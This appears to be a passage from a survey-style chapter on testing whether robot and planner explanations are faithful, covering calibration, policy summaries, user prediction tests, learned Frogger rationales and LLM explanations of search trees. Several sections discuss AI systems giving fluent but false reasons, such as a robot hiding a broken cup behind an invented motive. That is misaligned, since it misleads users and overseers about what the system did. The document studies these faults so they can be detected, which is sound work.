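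A planner that relies on random simulations may choose a different action when rerun, even if nothing in its model has changed. If the delivery robot estimated each plan from 100 simulated trips, it would wrongly rank driving straight on above looking first about 16% of the time. The program should repeat the planning many times with and without the stated reason, or use at least 1,000 simulations per plan, which makes such mistakes rare.

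Some software already has most of what this check needs. *LogiEx* (2026), a system that explains transit planning, lets users ask "what if?" questions that trigger new searches under the conditions they name. The paper presents this as a way for people to steer the planning, but a robot could use the same kind of search to check its own explanations.

Planning again won't reliably reveal wrong numbers. If the robot replaced its 9% chance of a shut door with a mistaken 20%, the short corridor would take 3.6 minutes on average, still less than the long one's 5. The robot would choose the same action, so the test would miss the error even though the mistaken figure is more than twice the correct one.

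### Comparing a summary with the policy

An explanation of a whole policy needs a test that covers many decisions. In his survey, Saulières distinguishes between policies that people can read directly and *surrogate models*, which are readable imitations of an opaque policy. He lists more than 50 works on directly readable policies and about 35 on surrogates. A directly readable policy always matches the robot's behaviour because the robot follows it, but a surrogate may not, so engineers need to measure how often and how badly it differs.

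Let π be the planner's policy, σ the simplified one, and d(b) the share of decisions that the robot makes with belief b. The two useful measures are

agreement = Σ d(b) × [1 if σ(b) = π(b), otherwise 0]

loss = Σ d(b) × (Q(b, π(b)) − Q(b, σ(b)))

where Q is the action value. The loss is how much reward the robot would give up on average by taking the simplified policy's action and then going back to its own plan.

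The two measures can rank summaries in opposite orders. Suppose that of every 100 trips, the delivery robot makes 30 in the morning, when the door is open 90% of the time; 60 in the afternoon, when it is open 70% of the time; and 10 in the evening, when it is open 30% of the time. One summary is "I always check the door." Another is "I check the door in the afternoon and drive straight on at other times."

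| | Planner | "Always check" | "Check in the afternoon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, 30 trips | drive straight on, 2.8 min | 3.2 min | 2.8 min |
| Afternoon, 60 trips | look first, 3.9 min | 3.9 min | 3.9 min |
| Evening, 10 trips | long corridor, 5.0 min | 5.4 min | 7.6 min |
| Agreement | | 60% | 90% |
| Extra time per 100 trips | | 15 min | 26 min |

The second summary agrees with the planner far more often, so someone who had to predict the robot would prefer it. Its mistakes are rare but serious, so someone who used the rule to drive a cart through the same building would prefer the first summary.

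An average can still hide a dangerous exception. The speed rule that Mazzi and colleagues fitted to their driving robot matched over 99% of its recorded decisions, but the exceptions included driving fast with almost no information about the path ahead. Engineers should therefore check the largest single losses as well as the average.

Neither measure tests whether the reasons in a summary are correct. "I stop at the door in the afternoon to let people pass" predicts the same actions as "I stop at the door in the afternoon to see if it's open", so each measure gives the two summaries the same score.

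### Checking whether 78% means 78%

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a scouting robot could report that it was 78% confident in its assessment of a building. Such a figure can be wrong in two ways. It may differ from the figure the planner used, which a program can check by looking up the planner's value. It may also match the planner's figure but not how often the robot is right. To test for this second error, engineers collect all the buildings for which the robot reported about 78% confidence, find out how often it was right, and do the same for its other figures. If the figures match the results, the robot's probabilities are called calibrated.

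The test needs a lot of data. A perfectly calibrated robot that says "78%" 100 times will usually be right between 70 and 86 times, so being right 72 times doesn't show that a robot is miscalibrated. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points takes about 1,650 cases, and more if the cases aren't independent. For example, fifty trips past a door that is shut all week for repairs are closer to one observation than to fifty.

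The delivery robot also has to learn whether its door readings were correct. Its records can show how reliable an "open" reading is, but not a "shut" one, because after a "shut" reading it takes the long corridor and doesn't find out whether the door was shut. Someone would have to check the door on some of those trips, or the robot would have to go and look.

Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. A robot that ignored its camera and always gave a 70% chance of an open door would be perfectly calibrated. A robot that gave 91% after an "open" reading and 23% after a "shut" one would also be perfectly calibrated, but far more useful. The Brier score distinguishes the two. It is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The first robot scores 0.21 and the second 0.11.

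A figure can also be calibrated on average but wrong in each situation where it is used. If a camera misses 10% of gunmen by day and 50% at night, and gunmen are equally common at both times, its average miss rate is 30%, which is too high by day and too low at night.

When the test shows that a figure is wrong, it has to be corrected in the planning model as well as in the explanation. Suppose the door turns out to be open after only 60% of "open" readings. If the robot said "60%" but kept planning with 91%, its forecast would be accurate, but it would misrepresent the reason for its choice, because at 60% it should take the long corridor. Until the model is corrected, the robot should give both figures to be honest: "I'm going by a 91% chance that it's open, but lately I've been right only 60% of the time."

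### Asking people to predict the robot

These tests compare the explanation with the planner or the world, but they don't measure what the listener understood. Researchers often just ask people whether they understood, which is poor evidence. In Wang and colleagues' later study, people who were given a confidence figure felt they understood the robot better but were worse at finding its fault. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for measuring what people do with an explanation instead, such as how well they debug an agent or work with it.

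One measure of an explanation is whether people who receive it can predict the agent's next action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants watched an agent play and asked it "why?" and "why not?" questions. They then watched a new ten-second clip and chose among three descriptions of what the agent would do next, or "I don't know", which reduces lucky guesses. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a goal. The researchers changed the conditions partway through, so participants had to correct what they had learned.

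A prediction can be right or wrong, unlike a rating. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore undervalues prediction when it classes it as a subjective measure because it depends on human answers.

The choice of questions decides what the test can detect. Anyone who has watched the delivery robot for an afternoon can predict that it will stop at the door, whatever they think its reason is. Better questions would be ones that a person with the wrong idea gets wrong:

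- "The corridor is empty. Will the robot stop at the door?" It will, but someone who has heard that it stops to let people pass would say no.
- "The robot has learned that the door is open 95% of the time. Will it stop?" It won't, because it skips the check above 81%.
- "The camera has just shown the door as shut. Which way will the robot go?" It will take the long corridor.
- "Out of the next 20 afternoon trips, how many will take more than six minutes?" The answer is about four, and only people who have understood the odds will come close.

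The third question has to include the reading. Without it, even a perfect listener could only guess that the robot will take the short corridor, the more likely route, and would be wrong three times in ten.

Neither correct predictions nor a matching summary proves that someone knows the robot's reasons. A change in people's behaviour doesn't show that an explanation was true either, because a well-chosen lie can also change behaviour. These tests on people must therefore be done in addition to the checks against the planner.

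### Rationales learned from human speech

Wang and colleagues' templates are easy to check but stiff. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network on people's explanations of their own actions. The resulting rationales sound like human reasons but may not be the agent's actual reasons.

The researchers collected their examples from 60 people who played *Frogger*, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds while the player explained it aloud. Software turned the speech into text, which players could correct, producing over 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons. The network learned to turn a description of the board and a move into a sentence, as a translation program turns one language into another. One version was given only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the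 frog, and the other was given the whole board.

In the first study, 128 people rated rationales for five moves on four questions, including whether a rationale helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. On all four, they rated the network's rationales above ones picked at random from the players' remarks but below the best human ones. A second study, with 65 people, compared the two versions of the network. The whole-board version gave 48 people more confidence in the agent's ability, against 15 for the narrow one. By similar margins, people preferred the whole-board version for a robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

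These results concern how the sentences sound. The moves in the first study came from human players, and the second study used the same set of rationales, so there was no planner to compare the rationales with. The two versions also gave different reasons for the same moves. When the frog moved right, the narrow version's rationale mentioned cars to the left and in front, while the whole-board version's mentioned being closer to the centre, with more time to react. People thought the agent planned further ahead when they read the second kind, though only the network that generated the sentences had changed.

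A delivery robot trained on what people say when they stop in corridors would probably learn to say "I stopped to let people pass." Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their method sacrifices accuracy about the agent's decisions for speed and may need support from other kinds of explanation. Han and Norton propose that a robot with low confidence in a generated explanation should use one written by experts instead. This safeguard is sensible if the robot's confidence reflects a check against the planner, and not just how natural the sentence sounds.

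### Language models that describe a search tree

Language models can write equally natural explanations from the planner's records. Most of this work concerns *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which many online planners use. It simulates possible futures from the present situation, returns more often to actions that have done well, and records how often it tried each action and the average result. The records form a tree that even experts find hard to read. Only a handful of methods for explaining MCTS exist, according to *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025).

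An, Baier and colleagues (2024) began without a language model in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*. Their planner assigns passengers to minibuses. A dispatcher fills in a question template, and the program turns the question into a formula in computation tree logic, which describes what holds in some or all branches of a tree. The program checks the formula against the search tree and uses another template to present the result. If the search has barely explored the option in question, the program extends that part of the tree before checking.

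Random outcomes make it harder to translate a question into logic. The paper gives two formulas for whether a passenger will be dropped off late. One is true if the passenger is late in every simulated future, and the other is true if the passenger is on time in every simulated future. If the passenger is late in one future out of ten, both formulas are false.

The program therefore adds figures, and these need care too. One example gives an average delay of 23 minutes and a 10% chance of missing the requested time. The 23 minutes seem to apply only to the late cases, so the average over all cases would be closer to two minutes. The 10% also seems to be a share of the nodes in the search tree, not a probability. For example, when the delivery robot looks first, its trip can end in five ways. One of these, a shut door after an "open" reading, happens on 6% of trips, but counting endings would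 put it at 20%.

In the user study, 82 people rated these explanations alongside a map and a picture of the search tree. They rated the explanations highest for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. But the study did not test whether participants could predict the planner's decisions or spot a bad assignment.

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which lets people ask questions in their own words. A language model sorts each question into one of 26 types and writes the logic, ordinary code calculates the evidence from the search tree, and the model turns that evidence into an answer. The researchers tested it on 620 questions using FactCC, which automatically checks whether a text is factually consistent with a reference. On the stricter of two counts, the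 score rose from 26% for the language model Llama 3.1 alone to 68% with the framework, and from 42% to 72% with a GPT model. Access to calculated evidence clearly helps, but more than a quarter of the answers still failed. The check also only compares wording with a reference paragraph, so it can't establish that an answer gives the reason for the planner's decision.

*LogiEx* reports gains of up to 1.6 times in factual consistency and 7.9 times in similarity to reference answers. These figures are so close to the earlier ones that they probably come from the same experiment. *LogiEx* also reports that practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives, which is another finding about preference.

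Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, leave out the logic, because experts have to rewrite it for every new task. Their language model, Llama 3.3, works out what the question refers to and writes an answer from the recorded tree. They tried it on 21 questions about an agent that crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in it:

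| Step | Correct |
|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 |
| State the question refers to | 20 of 21 |
| Action the question refers to | 15 of 21 |
| Path the question refers to | 19 of 21 |
| Whether the tree holds enough evidence | 21 of 21 |
| Answer mentions all the required evidence | 15 of 21 |

The perfect score came from hand-written rules with a person involved, not from the language model. The last row shows only whether the answer mentions the required items, not whether it gets them right.

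Their sample answer shows why that matters. The model's explanation for moving left is that left had the best average value, which matches the tree. But it gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. Moving left had a risk of 58.4%, so left was riskier than down by the first figure but safer by the second. The answer also omits moving up and presents risk as a separate reason for rejecting the alternatives, although the search seems to compare average values, in which risk is only one factor. Lu and colleagues point out the missing action but not the conflicting figures. They describe the work as preliminary and have not yet tested it on users.

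### Checking claims before the robot speaks

A program can easily catch this kind of error by checking the draft first. The robot has to save the belief, model and action values behind each decision, because an online planner will soon replace them. The program then splits the draft into claims and tests each against that record.

Suppose the camera has just shown an open door, and a language model drafts: "I stopped to let people pass. There's a 20% chance that the door is shut, but the short way is still faster, so I'll be there in three minutes."

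| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped to let people pass | Remove crowds and plan again | Still stops, so delete |
| 20% chance of a shut door | Look up the belief | Replace with 9% |
| Short way is faster | Compare the averages, 2.7 and 5 min | True on average, so add "on average" |
| There in three minutes | List the possible times | Only 1, 6 or 10 min, so replace |

The robot could then say, "I stopped to check the door. It looks open, but there's a 9% chance it's shut. The short way is faster on average. I'll probably be there in a minute, but about one time in four it takes six minutes or more."

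The program should insert the numbers itself, so the language model can't change them while polishing the sentence. If no check applies to a claim, the robot should drop the claim or use a template.

Splitting text into claims can go wrong, and so can working out what the listener asked. Llama 3.3 misidentified the action in 6 of the 21 questions about the lake. After such a mistake, every statement in the answer could pass its check even though the answer is about the wrong action. The robot can guard against this by naming the action in its reply: "You're asking why I didn't go the long way."

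### How much simplification is honest

Even with a perfect checker, someone must decide which omissions to allow. Sakai and Nagai observe that people often explain themselves with a process they didn't use. In one example, a robot solves a difficult mathematics problem with a complex formula but explains the solution with a figure, which seems harmless to them. In another, a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains the purchase by saying that the old cup was dirty or that it's the user's birthday. Most people would be furious to find out. Sakai and Nagai leave open how far people would tolerate such explanations and whether a robot should ever give them.

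*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls a statement a lie only if the system knows it is false. Under a stricter definition, even the figure would count as a lie. The book notes that one could call any reconstructed reason a lie if it describes a model the system never used, and could call the shortest explanation a lie by omission because it may rely on the listener's false beliefs.

The delivery robot could easily exploit a false belief. If a caretaker thinks its camera never makes mistakes, the shortest explanation they will accept is that a quick look saves time, with no mention of camera errors. The caretaker will then feel misled the first time the robot looks, goes ahead and finds the door shut.

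One defence of learned rationales is that people, as Ehsan and colleagues point out, also communicate well by giving plausible motives, even when they have no conscious access to what produced their decisions. But listeners don't treat robots and people alike. Sakai and Nagai report a common belief that robots don't lie and that what they know is always correct. Baier and colleagues add that people may be quicker to see human qualities in systems that make a series of decisions. People are therefore likely to believe an invented human motive when a robot gives it.

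A workable rule is to ask whether the listener would decide or judge differently if they knew what the robot had left out. The figure is enough if the user wants to know why the answer is right. If they want to know how the robot found it, the robot should say, "I used a formula, but this picture shows why it works." Leaving out the broken cup is not acceptable, because the user would want to know that the robot breaks things. Whether an omission is acceptable depends on the question. For example, the robot can leave out crowds when explaining why it stopped, but should mention them when someone asks when it will arrive.

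An explanation can also be simplified without changing the reason it gives. In an example from Han and Norton, a robot arm can't find joint angles that would bring its hand to an object. It tells an engineer, "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found", and a bystander, "I could not reach the object." Both sentences describe the same failure, and the bystander can ask for more detail.

It is unclear how much people would trust a fluent but false explanation. In Ehsan and colleagues' second *Frogger* study, people's confidence in the agent depended on how its explanations were worded, although its moves were the same. The results of *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) are more reassuring. In a classical planning task without probabilities, explanations from a language model made people better at judging plans but had little effect on trust, which depended mainly on whether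 the plans were correct. People who can check a plan may rely less on how its explanation sounds. Someone watching a robot at a door usually can't check its plan, so the *Frogger* result may be the better guide there.

User studies could help settle this by giving some participants the planner's real reason and others an equally fluent false one, such as "I stopped to let people pass." If both groups gave similar ratings for trust and understanding, those ratings would not be evidence of faithfulness. Ehsan and colleagues' random rationales were a weak version of this test because many of them mentioned things that weren't on the screen.
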